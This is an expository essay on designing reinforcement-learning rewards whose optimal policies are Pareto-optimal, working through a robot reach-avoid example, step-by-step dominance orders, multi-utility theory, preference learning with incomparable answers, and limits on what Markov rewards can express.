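# Designing rewards that guarantee Pareto-optimal behaviour

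## Rewards, policies and Pareto-optimality

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. It has no other description of the task, so whoever writes the reward rule decides what the agent will try to do.

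The designer of a reward function usually knows that some behaviour is plainly better than other behaviour. For example, a robot that reaches its destination sooner and crashes less often is better than one that is slower and crashes more. But the designer often has no idea how many seconds of delay one percentage point of crash risk is worth, and any reward function implies an answer. A more modest goal is a reward under which the agent's best policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is plainly better. *Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Raman and colleagues, 2022) shows how to choose such rewards for tasks that consist of reaching good states and avoiding bad ones.

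### The Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities T(s, a, s′) that give the chance of moving to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. If the history matters, the designer has to include it in the state. For example, the state of a robot at a locked door has to include whether the robot has picked up the key.

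A Markov reward is restricted in the same way. It may depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on anything earlier. Zhou and colleagues let the reward depend only on the state, so the designer picks one number for each kind of state.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or its probabilities over actions, in each state. Even a small problem with ten states and four actions has 4¹⁰ (about a million) policies that never randomise. Because the transitions involve chance, one policy can produce many different runs, and the designer has to judge the policy by the distribution of those runs.

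Each run has a return, the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ shrinks a reward for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at step 3 adds 0.9³ = 0.729 to the return. Discounting also keeps the return finite when a run never ends. For example, a reward of r at every step adds up to r/(1 − γ), or 10r when γ = 0.9. The agent maximises the expected return, which is the average return over all the runs its policy can produce, weighted by their probability. An optimal policy is any policy with the highest expected return, and there can be several.

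An absorbing state is one that the agent cannot leave. In reach-avoid tasks, the goal states (the ones to reach) and the obstacle states (the ones to avoid) are absorbing, and every other state is a background state. The designer has to decide whether the agent receives an absorbing state's reward once, on arrival, after which the run ends, or at every step forever. At γ = 0.9, a goal that gives +1 at every step forever is worth ten times as much as a goal that gives +1 once. Zhou and colleagues use the single reward when they calculate the value of a policy.

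### A robot with five behaviours

A robot has to reach a loading bay without falling down a staircase. The bay is the goal, the staircase is the obstacle, and the floor in between is background. The robot starts at step 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Reaching the bay or the staircase gives a single reward and ends the run. The robot can choose from five behaviours.

| Behaviour | Run ends at | Chance of goal | Chance of obstacle |
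|---|---|---|---|
| Short | step 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Middle | step 5 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Long | step 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Quit | step 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wait | never | 0 | 0 |

Short takes the robot along the top of the stairs, Middle keeps it some distance away, and Long takes it all the way round. Quit takes it straight down the staircase, and Wait leaves it standing on the floor for ever. No designer wants Quit, but it belongs on the list because a quick fall minimises the total penalty if the penalty for each background step is large enough.

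Now suppose the designer sets the reward at −1 for the obstacle, −0.1 for each background step and +1 for the goal, figures that Zhou and colleagues use in one of their own examples. Short spends steps 0, 1 and 2 in the background, which costs

−0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = −0.271.

The payment on arrival comes at step 3 and so counts for 0.729 of its face value. A run that ends at the goal therefore returns −0.271 + 0.729 = 0.458, and a run that ends at the obstacle returns −0.271 − 0.729 = −1. Weighting the two by their chances gives the expected return of Short:

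0.9 × 0.458 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.312.

That single figure combines delay and danger at an exchange rate the designer never specified. A robot certain to reach the goal at step 4 would lose 0.344 over its four background steps and gain 0.656 on arrival, which also gives 0.312. The two values are equal even before rounding. So with these three rewards and this discount factor, a 10% chance of falling down the stairs lowers the value exactly as much as arriving one step later. Few people who chose −1, −0.1 and +1 would have predicted this exchange rate, let alone intended it.

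### The reward-design problem

Reinforcement learning normally takes the reward as given and looks for the policy, while reward design does the reverse. In Zhou and colleagues' formulation, the designer starts with a set of desirable policies and has to find a reward function whose optimal policy belongs to that set. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a designer, Alice, who has to decide what the task is and find a signal that conveys it to an agent, Bob. Alice may know everything about the environment, including why nobody should fall down the stairs, but she has to convey the task to Bob through numerical rewards alone.

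Rewards are hard to design largely because most tasks have no common unit for comparing outcomes. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, point out that rewards work best when every outcome can be valued in one unit, such as time, money or energy, and that it is hard to assign a sensible value to a scuffed wall or a dropped fork. Chance makes the comparison harder. Zhou and colleagues ask whether a designer should accept an 8% higher probability of hitting an obstacle in exchange for a 5% better chance of reaching the goal, to show how quickly intuition fails. The designer chooses some number anyway, and it stands in for their actual preferences. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) builds this into its model, in which the agent optimises a proxy reward that only approximates what the designer prefers.

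Using a language model to write the reward has not removed the difficulty. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) had Gemini 3 write rewards for pandemic lockdown rules, insulin dosing and highway driving, and checked whether each reward ranked sample runs in the same order as a known true reward. Giving the model an extremely detailed description of the true reward often produced no better match than giving it no description. Their own method, which learns the weights from comparisons between imagined runs, did better, but a person or model still has to make the comparisons, and each one requires a judgement about a trade-off.

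### Partial orders and Pareto-optimality

A designer who cannot quantify every trade-off can still rank some pairs of policies. Mathematicians call such a ranking a partial order. If A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A must rank above C, and no policy may rank above itself. The order may leave some pairs of policies unranked, and these pairs are called incomparable.

One option dominates another when it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. An option is Pareto-optimal when no available option dominates it. Suppose a commuter cares about time and cost. The train takes 30 minutes and costs £5, the bus takes 50 minutes and costs £2, and a taxi takes 40 minutes and costs £20. The train dominates the taxi because it is faster and cheaper. The train and the bus are incomparable because the train is faster but the bus is cheaper, so choosing between them depends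 on whether the commuter thinks saving 20 minutes is worth £3. The train and the bus are therefore both Pareto-optimal, and the taxi is not.

Calling an option Pareto-optimal is weaker praise than it sounds. Walking for three hours at no cost is Pareto-optimal too, because nothing else on the list is free. A Pareto-optimal option also doesn't necessarily beat everything outside the Pareto-optimal set. For example, the bus does not dominate the taxi, because the taxi is faster. Zhou and colleagues write that the Pareto-optimal policies are all better than the dominated ones, but this holds only for the set as a whole, since every dominated option loses to some undominated option but not necessarily to each of them. The criterion rules out clear mistakes but does not resolve the difficult trade-offs among the options that remain.

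Pareto-optimality has the merit of always being achievable when the list of options is finite. A search can start at any option and keep moving to one that dominates it. Because dominance is consistent, the search can never return to an earlier option, so it must eventually stop at one that nothing dominates. For policies, the criteria are how likely the agent is to have reached a goal or an obstacle by each step.

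Pareto-optimality goes back to the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Mornati (2013), in *Pareto optimality in the work of Pareto*, traces a first version to 1894 and the definitive one to 1902. In his *Manuel* of 1906, Pareto described a position from which any small move makes some people better off and others worse off. He needed such a criterion because he held that different people's satisfactions cannot be added up, and he conceded that it could not decide between free competition and collectivism. The view of a reward function as a program is much more recent. Littman and colleagues treat the MDP as the input, the reward function as the program and the policy as the output, and they want one program to work on all inputs. Michael Littman also co-wrote Abel and colleagues' paper on which preferences a reward can express, and Zhou and colleagues' paper, whose "Tiered Reward" is a class of rewards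 that satisfy inequalities between the values of good, neutral and bad states.

### What a guarantee can cover

The claim that a reward guarantees good behaviour may be about the optimal policy, every environment, or the policy that a learning algorithm finds. A reward can guarantee good behaviour in one of these senses but not in another.

A guarantee about the optimal policy means that, in a given MDP, every policy with the highest expected return is in the desirable set. For five behaviours, this can be checked by hand. It doesn't restrict how the other policies are ranked. Zhou and colleagues require only this guarantee. Abel and colleagues also study a stricter requirement, in which the designer specifies an ordering of policies and the expected returns must reproduce every comparison in it.

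A guarantee for every environment requires an environment-independent reward, meaning a single reward rule that works whatever the transition probabilities are. The designer has to know which states are goals and which are obstacles, but not how likely the agent is to slip when moving between them. Littman and colleagues show how an ordinary reward can fail here, using an agent that chooses between two actions. The first action takes the agent through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. The second takes it to the goal without touching a bad state with probability 1 − p, but traps it in a bad state for ever with probability p. The designer wants the highest chance of reaching the goal without touching a bad state, so the second action is always right, because the first always passes through one.

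Let γ be 0.8, let the goal pay +1 once, and let each step in a bad state carry a penalty of r. Counting from the step after the choice, the sure route earns 0.8 − r. The gamble earns 0.8(1 − p) − 5rp, since an agent stuck for ever loses r/(1 − 0.8) = 5r. The agent therefore prefers the gamble when r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p. At p = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 is enough. At p = 0.3, 1 − 5p is negative, so no penalty works, and a larger one only makes the gamble worse relative to the sure route. (A bonus for entering bad states would work, as Littman and colleagues note, though it would surely cause other problems.) A somewhat more slippery floor thus made the reward useless, although the designer changed nothing about the task. The failure depends on the agent being able to pass through a bad state and carry on. If all obstacles are absorbing, meaning that they end the run as the staircase does, the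 route through the bad state never reaches the goal and the conflict disappears.

Even if an optimal policy exists, the agent may never find it in training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the usual caveat that learning the optimal policy depends on suitable assumptions about the environment, the exploration and the learning procedure. *RDA* (2026), on automated reward design, includes the learning algorithm in the problem definition and scores a reward by the policy that this algorithm returns, so a reward that does well with one algorithm may do badly with another.

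For some objectives, no algorithm can guarantee a good policy after a fixed number of trials. Littman and colleagues consider the instruction "stay in the good state for ever", written in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Suppose one action keeps the agent in the good state with probability exactly 1 and another does so with probability very slightly below 1. Only the first satisfies the instruction in the long run, and in the worst case no fixed number of trials is enough to tell them apart. Discounted rewards are less sensitive to small errors: if the agent's estimates of the transition probabilities are close enough to the truth, the policy it computes from them earns close to the best possible return. However, that policy may not be Pareto-optimal. For example, a policy that copies the optimal one but wastes a step in one run out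 of a thousand loses almost nothing in return, yet the optimal policy can still dominate it.

Abel and colleagues deliberately study only what a reward can express, not learning. Zhou and colleagues prove their result about optimal policies, but support the claim of fast learning only with experiments and leave a theoretical guarantee about learning speed to future work.

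## Stating which policies are better than which

Before dominance can rank the robot's five behaviours, the designer needs an exact rule for comparing two policies.

### The step-by-step order

Zhou and colleagues write the criteria as inequalities, one pair for each step. Let g_t be the probability that the agent first reaches a goal at exactly step t, and let o_t be the same probability for an obstacle. Their running totals are

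G(t) = g₀ + g₁ + … + g_t and O(t) = o₀ + o₁ + … + o_t.

Policy A dominates policy B if G_A(t) ≥ G_B(t) and O_A(t) ≤ O_B(t) at every step t, and at least one of these inequalities is strict at some step.

Zhou and colleagues define g_t and o_t as the probability of being in a goal or obstacle state at step t, but their proof uses the probability of first reaching one in exactly t steps. These differ because an agent that enters an absorbing state stays there at every later step. Suppose policy A reaches the goal at step 1 or step 3 with equal probability, and policy B always reaches it at step 2. The probability of having reached the goal by step 1 is 0.5 for A and 0 for B, but by step 2 it is 0.5 for A and 1 for B, so neither dominates. If we instead add up the probabilities of being at the goal, A has 0.5, 1 and 2 after steps 1, 2 and 3, while B has 0, 1 and 2, and both gain 1 per step from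 then on, so A dominates B. First arrivals are the safer choice, since the proof uses them and their totals remain probabilities.

Statisticians call this kind of comparison first-order stochastic dominance. The arrival time at the goal is a random number, which is infinite if the agent never arrives. A's arrival time is stochastically earlier than B's if, for every deadline, A is at least as likely as B to have arrived by then. Any bonus that shrinks with delay then has at least as high an expected value under A as under B. The obstacle condition works the same way for penalties.

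For the robot, the totals change only at steps 1, 3, 5 and 6. Each cell below gives G(t) and then O(t).

| Behaviour | Step 1 | Step 3 | Step 5 | Step 6 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 / 0 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.9 / 0.1 |
| Middle | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.95 / 0.05 |
| Long | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Quit | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| Wait | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

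The other four behaviours all dominate Quit. Long dominates Wait, because neither ever falls and only Long reaches the bay. Short and Middle do not dominate Wait, because both risk a fall.

Short, Middle and Long are incomparable. On safety alone, Long ranks first, Middle second and Short third, because Long's obstacle total is never above Middle's and Middle's is never above Short's. But Short has the highest goal total at steps 3 and 4, Middle at step 5, and Long from step 6. The order ranks five of the ten possible pairs.

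Zhou and colleagues propose being indifferent between policies that the order does not rank. This is harmless if it means only that any Pareto-optimal policy will do, but literal indifference leads to a contradiction. Wait is incomparable to Short, and Short is incomparable to Long, so a designer who was indifferent within both pairs would also have to be indifferent between Wait and Long. Yet Long dominates Wait. Indifference also differs from incomparability when one option improves slightly. If Short's risk of a fall dropped from 10% to 9%, a designer who had been indifferent between Short and Long would now choose Short, but the step-by-step order would still not rank the two.

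### Why chance leaves policies unranked

In a deterministic environment, every action has one certain result, so a policy that never randomises produces exactly one run. That run reaches a goal at some step, hits an obstacle at some step, or does neither. We can list these outcomes from best to worst:

goal at step 1, goal at step 2, …, neither, …, obstacle at step 2, obstacle at step 1.

Any two policies can then be compared by their places on the list, so the order is total, apart from ties between policies with the same outcome. (A policy that tosses a coin brings chance back in, even if the environment has none.)

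When outcomes depend on chance, a policy becomes a lottery over the list. Short has a 0.9 chance of third place and a 0.1 chance of a place near the bottom, while Long is certain of sixth place. Choosing between them requires knowing how much better third place is than sixth, and how much worse a place near the bottom is than either, but the list gives only the order.

It follows from the definitions that the step-by-step order ranks two lotteries exactly when the list alone determines which is better. The probability of doing at least as well as "goal at step t" is G(t), and the probability of doing at least as well as "obstacle at step t" is 1 − O(t − 1). So A dominates B when A is at least as likely as B to do as well as or better than each outcome on the list, and more likely for some outcome. Any scoring of outcomes that follows the list then gives A at least as high an expected score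 as B. When two policies are incomparable, some pair of scorings that follow the list will rank them in opposite orders.

### Plotting the curves

Zhou and colleagues draw each policy as a shaded band, with time on the horizontal axis and a vertical axis from −1 to 1. The upper edge is G(t), which rises with the chance of reaching the goal, and the lower edge is −1 + O(t), which rises with the chance of hitting an obstacle. Better policies therefore have wider bands. One policy dominates another when its band completely covers the other's.

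For the robot, Long's band runs from −1 to 0 until step 6 and from −1 to 1 afterwards. Wait's band always runs from −1 to 0, so Long's covers it. Short's band runs from −0.9 to 0.9 after step 3. Neither Long's nor Short's band covers the other, because Short's reaches higher between steps 3 and 5 and Long's reaches lower after step 3. Quit's band disappears at step 1.

Zhou and colleagues apply this plot to a small grid from Russell and Norvig's textbook, with one goal and one lava square, where moves can slip. Always moving right is slightly more likely to reach the goal than always moving left, but also more likely to hit the lava, so the two policies are incomparable. A policy that steers towards the goal covers "always right" but not "always left". A more cautious policy dominates "always left", so "always left" is not Pareto-optimal. A designer who compares a policy with only one competitor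 can easily miss that another policy dominates it.

### Other ways to write the preference

The step-by-step order has an inequality for every step, and a designer may want something shorter. One option is to keep only the discounted goal arrival X_g and the discounted obstacle arrival X_o:

X_g = g₀ + γg₁ + γ²g₂ + … and X_o = o₀ + γo₁ + γ²o₂ + …

A higher X_g and a lower X_o are better. With γ = 0.9, the five behaviours have these values:

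| Behaviour | X_g | X_o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.656 | 0.073 |
| Middle | 0.561 | 0.030 |
| Long | 0.531 | 0 |
| Quit | 0 | 0.9 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

For all ten pairs, comparing the totals gives the same result as comparing step by step, though in general it ranks more pairs. Rearranging the sum gives X_g = (1 − γ)(G(0) + γG(1) + γ²G(2) + …), and the same holds for X_o. A policy that dominates another step by step therefore also dominates it on the totals at every discount factor, so any policy that is Pareto-optimal on the totals is also Pareto-optimal step by step.

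The extra rankings come from the discount factor. Suppose someone fences off the stairs, so that Short gets stuck 10% of the time instead of falling. Short and Long are still incomparable step by step, because Short is faster and Long is more reliable. On the totals, both have an X_o of 0, so Short dominates Long with an X_g of 0.656 to 0.531. But at γ = 0.99, Long dominates Short with an X_g of 0.941 to 0.873. The ranking switches at γ ≈ 0.965. A designer who uses the totals therefore trades speed against reliability by choosing γ, perhaps without noticing. The totals leave a pair unranked only when one policy has both the higher X_g and the higher X_o.

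Another option is to compare only the probabilities of ever reaching a goal or an obstacle. This makes Long the single best behaviour, since it always arrives and never falls. If one policy has a higher chance of both outcomes than another, the two remain unranked, as Short and Wait do. More seriously, this comparison ignores speed. A robot that reaches the bay after a million steps ties with Long, so a policy can be Pareto-optimal by this standard even though another achieves the same result sooner.

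Weng (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards*, considers a designer who can rank the rewards but not put numbers on them, and gives an example in which the better policy depends on the numbers chosen. In state 1, an agent can collect a small reward at every step. It can also take a big reward, but half the time this sends it to state 2, where it gets nothing for one step before returning. With γ = 0.5 and rewards of 2, 1 and 0, going for the big reward is better, by 3.2 to 2. With rewards of 10, 9 and 0, which have the same order, the small reward is better, by 18 to 16.

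Weng's order compares the discounted time that a policy spends at or above each class of reward, where step t counts as γ^t. The policy that goes for the big reward spends 1.6 discounted steps at "big" and 1.6 at "small or better", while the cautious policy spends 0 and 2. Neither dominates, which is right because changing the numbers assigned to the rewards can reverse which policy is better.

Weng (2017), in *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making*, proves the link to ordinary rewards. If the classes have values x₁ < x₂ < … < x_d, then the expected return equals

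x₁ × (total time) + (x₂ − x₁) × (time at class 2 or above) + … + (x_d − x_{d−1}) × (time at class d).

Every policy has the same total discounted time, 1/(1 − γ), when runs never end, and the gaps between reward values are all positive. A policy that dominates another on these times therefore has at least as high a return for any reward values in the right order.

For the robot, with the goal as the top class and the obstacle as the bottom one, this order is the same as the order on X_g and X_o, as long as time still counts after the robot arrives. Its time at the goal is then 10X_g, and its time at background or better is 10 − 10X_o. If the count stops on arrival, Wait spends 10 discounted steps at background or better and Long only 5.2, so Long does not dominate Wait. A designer who uses Weng's order therefore has to keep counting time in absorbing states indefinitely.

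Adding classes can also leave more pairs of policies unranked. Suppose the designer ranks a wet patch of floor below dry floor, and Long crosses the patch at steps 1 and 2. Long now spends 8.29 discounted steps on dry floor or better, while Wait, which never moves the robot, spends 10, so Long again fails to dominate Wait. Weng concedes that the order is "generally not very discriminating".

In a later paper, Weng, in *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes*, notes that it leaves too many undominated policies and offers two ways to complete it. The designer can choose a reference policy and prefer whichever policy is most likely to do better than it, when each class counts in proportion to the time spent there. This is equivalent to setting numerical rewards, so it replaces the problem of choosing numbers with the problem of choosing a reference. Alternatively, the designer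 can compare a quantile, such as the median class. Short, Middle and Long all spend more than half their discounted time at the goal, so they tie on the median. The fifth percentile separates Short, which spends 7.3% of its discounted time at the obstacle, from the other two. (Weng also considers lexicographic orders, in which no amount of a lower class makes up for any loss of a higher one.)

### Ranking by several utilities at once

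Economists studied incomplete rankings of lotteries well before reinforcement learning existed. In John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard theory, a person with consistent preferences ranks lotteries by the expected value of a single utility function. One of its assumptions, called completeness, is that the person can compare any two lotteries. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a parallel theory without this assumption. Aumann doubted that even a perfectly rational person needs complete preferences.

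A single utility function can't fully describe an incomplete ranking. It can agree with every comparison the ranking makes, but because any two numbers can be compared, it also ranks the pairs that were left open. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, use a set of utility functions instead. Lottery A is at least as good as lottery B if and only if A has at least as high an expected utility under every function in the set. If some functions give A the higher expected utility and others give it to B, the two lotteries are unranked. Dubra and colleagues prove that such a set exists, and is essentially unique, whenever the ranking satisfies the other standard axioms and the possible prizes form a compact metric space, as any finite list of prizes does.

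The orders for the robot all have this form. For the step-by-step order, the committee has two members for each step t. One gives 1 point if the robot has reached the bay by step t, and the other gives 1 point if it has not fallen by then. Their expected scores are G(t) and 1 − O(t). For the order on discounted totals, the committee has only two members, with scores X_g and −X_o. The order on totals ranks more pairs of policies because its smaller committee disagrees less often.

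The size of the set also matters for the theory. One of the theorems in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* is false as stated, but Aumann (1964) showed in a correction that it holds if a finite number of linear functions define the order, or under a stronger continuity assumption. The order on X_g and X_o meets the first condition, but the step-by-step order, as written, meets it only if the task has a deadline.

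A designer can't simply pick one member of the committee and maximise its score. Long is strictly better than Wait, but the two tie on X_o, so a robot that only minimises X_o might wait for ever. *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren, 2012) identifies the preferences for which there is a compact set of utilities that each preserve both strict preferences and ties. For the robot, any score that gives some weight to both totals will do this. Whether a reward can express the whole order exactly, including its gaps, is a separate and harder question.

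### Learning the order from people

Sometimes the designer has no order in mind and has to learn one from other people's judgements, usually by showing someone two runs and asking which is better. When people can't decide, researchers commonly discard the answer as an error. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) instead treats indecision as evidence that objectives conflict, as speed and safety do when someone can't choose between a fast run and a safe one.

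Drago and colleagues cite some behavioural evidence for their view. Tversky and Shafir (1992) found that people put off a decision more often when the options conflict, and Costa-Gomes and colleagues (2022) found that people who were allowed to defer chose more consistently than people who were forced to choose. People may also fail to answer because the question is unclear or they lack information. Drago and colleagues set those cases aside, but a real survey would have to identify them.

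Their method allows four answers: A is better, B is better, the two are equally good, or they are incomparable. It assumes that the person judges each run on d objectives, and it models the answers with an extension of the Bradley–Terry model. In the ordinary version, the probability of preferring A depends on the difference between two utilities. Here each objective i has its own difference δᵢ, positive if A is better on that objective. Let s be the sum of these differences, and let D be the square root of the sum of their squared deviations from their mean, so that D is large when the objectives disagree. The four answers get these scores:

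- A is better: s/2
- B is better: −s/2
- equally good: α
- incomparable: κD + β

The probability of each answer is proportional to e raised to its score. The constants α and β set how readily the person gives the last two answers, and κ sets how strongly disagreement between objectives leads the person to answer "incomparable".

With two objectives and α = 1, β = 0 and κ = 0.5, the model gives a 94% chance of "A is better" if A is better by 4 on both. If A is better by 4 on one and worse by 4 on the other, it gives a 78% chance of "incomparable". If the two policies are equal on both, the most likely answer is "equally good", at 48%.

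κ has to be chosen carefully because D measures how much the differences vary in size, not whether they point in opposite directions. If A is better by 4 on one objective and by 0.1 on the other, A dominates, but with κ = 1 the model gives "incomparable" a higher probability than "A is better". For two objectives, keeping κ below about 0.71 prevents this error. For three, κ has to lie between about 0.31 and 0.61 to prevent it and still give the right answers to extreme conflicts. For four or more, no value does both.

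Fitting the model is also harder than fitting an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Researchers normally choose the parameters that make the observed answers most probable, by minimising a loss equal to minus the logarithm of their probability. If the loss is convex, meaning that it is shaped like a bowl, any point that a search can't improve on by small steps is the best one overall. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that gives sensible answers in the extreme cases has a loss that is convex in the utility differences for all four answers. The example above shows why this is plausible. The loss for the answer "incomparable" is 0.25 when the differences are (4, −4) or (−4, 4), so a convex loss could be no higher than 0.25 halfway between them, at (0, 0), but the actual loss there is 1.74.

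A search may therefore settle on a poor set of parameters. Drago and colleagues bound the resulting error, but the bound includes a term that grows with the share of "incomparable" answers and does not shrink with more data. They give a procedure that finds the best parameters for two objectives by solving a finite number of convex problems, but finding an efficient procedure for three is still an open problem.

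Even perfect data does not fully determine the objectives. If each utility is a weighted sum of known features of the run, the comparisons are varied enough, and the learned model matches the person's answer probabilities exactly, then the data determines the sum of the objectives. With two objectives, it also determines each one, up to swapping their labels and rescaling how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the same answers.

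This limits which policies are guaranteed to be Pareto-optimal. Suppose the designer has also set κ at least as high as its true value, and trains a policy on a weighted sum of the learned objectives, with weights that add up to 1. If the weights are equal, the policy is optimal for the sum of the true objectives. It is still Pareto-optimal for the true objectives if the weights are within a distance of 1/√(d(d − 1)) of equal weights. For two objectives, this covers every pair of positive weights. For three, the distance is about 0.41, and beyond it Drago and colleagues guarantee only approximate Pareto-optimality, because positive weights on the learned objectives can correspond to a negative weight on a true one. Training would then push the policy to do worse on something the person wants. There may also be Pareto-optimal policies that no choice of weights produces.

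The method requires the number of objectives in advance. Drago and colleagues point out that finding the smallest number of utilities that explains a set of comparisons is NP-hard when the comparisons form a finite partial order, so no efficient method for all cases is known or expected. Even deciding whether three are enough is NP-complete. Small cases can still be easy. For the robot's five behaviours, X_g and X_o are enough, but one utility is not, because it cannot leave any pair unranked.

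The robot example shows another limitation of asking people about runs. Every run has a place on the list from "goal at step 1" to "obstacle at step 1", so someone who cares only about those outcomes never needs to answer "incomparable". The hard choices appear only between policies, where people have to weigh speed against the chance of a fall. According to Weng, most preference-based methods compare policies by asking which is more likely to produce the better run. Short produces a better run than Long 90% of the time, so it ranks higher by that rule, and it would still rank higher if every fall destroyed the robot. The rule can also produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. To find out what people think about Short and Long, the designer has to show them the probabilities as well as the runs.

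## Testing whether a reward can express the preference

Any two policies can be compared by their expected returns, but the designer's preference leaves some pairs unranked. Whether a reward can express the preference therefore depends on how much of the preference the expected returns must reproduce.

### Three demands on a reward

The strictest requirement is that the returns reproduce the whole order, including which pairs are incomparable. No reward can do this if any pair is incomparable, as Short and Long are, because either one return is higher or the two tie, and a tie would mean indifference.

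A designer might instead require that all acceptable policies, and no others, be optimal. If every Pareto-optimal behaviour is acceptable, Short, Middle and Long must all have the same, highest expected return. Suppose the reward is a once at the goal, −b once at the obstacle, and zero on background steps. The expected return is then aX_g − bX_o. Short ties with Long only if b/a = 1.71, and Middle ties with Long only if b/a = 1, so the three can never all tie.

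The designer could force a tie by penalising a floor tile that only Short crosses, but the penalty would work for only one set of transition probabilities. With a = b = 1, Short's return is 0.583 and the other two have returns of 0.531, so a penalty of 0.0575 at step 1 makes them equal. If slightly more slippery stairs raise Short's risk of a fall from 10% to 12%, its return drops to 0.502 and it is no longer optimal.

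The weakest demand is that no available policy dominates an optimal one. A reward meets this demand if the better policy of every ranked pair has the higher return, which is the one-way agreement that Aumann asks of a utility function. This is sufficient because a policy that dominated an optimal one would have a higher return, and no available policy can have a higher return than an optimal one. How the reward ranks incomparable pairs doesn't matter.

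Here are the robot's returns under two rewards.

| Behaviour | Obstacle −1, background −0.1, goal +1 | Obstacle −1, background 0, goal +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.312 | 0.583 |
| Middle | 0.122 | 0.531 |
| Long | 0.063 | 0.531 |
| Quit | −1 | −0.9 |
| Wait | −1 | 0 |

With no background penalty, the better behaviour has the higher return in all five ranked pairs. With a background penalty of 0.1, Wait and Quit tie at −1 even though Wait dominates Quit. Short is still optimal and nothing dominates it, so the one-way condition is sufficient but not necessary. But the tie would matter if the way to the bay were blocked, leaving only Wait and Quit, because the robot would then be indifferent between standing still and throwing itself down the stairs.

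Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, argue that a reward should rank all policies correctly, because training on a hard problem rarely finds the best policy and the reward must also compare the mediocre ones that training produces. This is a fair objection to considering only the optimal policy. The one-way condition answers part of it, since moving from a dominated policy to one that dominates it always raises the return, but the agent can still stop at a dominated policy.

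### Preferences that no Markov reward can express

A finite partial order over policies always has a numbering that respects it, because one can list better policies before worse ones and number them in that order. Expected returns are less flexible because they come from adding up rewards for individual steps, so two policies that behave alike in most states have related returns.

Suppose a robot shuttles between two rooms. Each room has a left door and a right door, and both lead to the other room. To spread the wear, the designer wants the robot to use the left door in one room and the right door in the other, and doesn't mind which way round. Write V(LR) for the return of using the left door in room 1 and the right door in room 2. The choice of door never affects where the robot goes, so each return is a sum of one part for room 1 and one part for room 2. Therefore

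V(LR) + V(RL) = V(LL) + V(RR).

If LR and RL both had higher returns than LL and RR, the left side would be larger than the right. So no Markov reward can express this preference, even though it is easy to state.

Abel and colleagues use the same pattern, exclusive or, to show that Markov rewards cannot express some tasks of each of three kinds. A task may be a set of acceptable policies, a partial order over policies, or a partial order over runs of a fixed length, such as "safely reach the goal in under thirty steps, or just get to the subgoal in under twenty". They consider only deterministic policies in a finite environment with a given discount factor. For a partial order, the returns have to reproduce only the comparisons that the designer lists, so even the one-way condition sometimes cannot be met. Changing the discount factor or the transition probabilities does not make the two-room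 task expressible.

Abel and colleagues also give a more natural example, "always move in the same direction" on a grid. The four acceptable policies, one for each direction, differ in every square. The paper's proofs explain why no reward can express this preference. From any acceptable policy, one can reach an optimal policy by changing the action in one state at a time without ever lowering the return, so every policy along the way must also be acceptable. But a policy that goes north everywhere except in one square is not acceptable, so changing one state at a time cannot lead from one of the four policies to another without passing through an unacceptable policy.

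Some sets can be expressed only if the acceptable policies may have different returns. In the two-room example, suppose that every policy except RR is acceptable. If LL, LR and RL have the same return, then by the equation above RR has that return too. But if each left door gives a reward of 1 and each right door gives 0, all three acceptable policies have higher returns than RR, and LL has the highest. Abel and colleagues call the version that requires equal returns "equal" and the version that allows different returns "range". The range version usually matters more to a designer who only wants to rule out bad behaviour.

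*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates the negative result as holding in any finite environment, which is slightly too strong. If the environment has only one state, a reward can make any non-empty set of actions optimal, so every set is expressible. The original theorem is only that inexpressible cases exist.

### A test by linear programming

For a known environment, Abel and colleagues give a procedure that finds a suitable reward or shows that there is none. It starts by computing, for each policy, the expected discounted number of times ρ(s, a) that the agent takes action a in state s. The policy's return is then

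V = sum over all s and a of R(s, a) × ρ(s, a).

The visit counts ρ don't depend on the reward, so the only unknowns are the numbers R(s, a), and V is linear in them. Each comparison "A is better than B" becomes a linear inequality, V_A ≥ V_B + ε, where ε is a margin. A linear program, a standard optimisation problem with linear constraints, finds the rewards with the largest margin. The rewards must stay within fixed limits, because otherwise doubling them all would double the margin. If the largest margin is positive, the rewards found express the preference. If it is zero, no Markov reward can express it in that environment.

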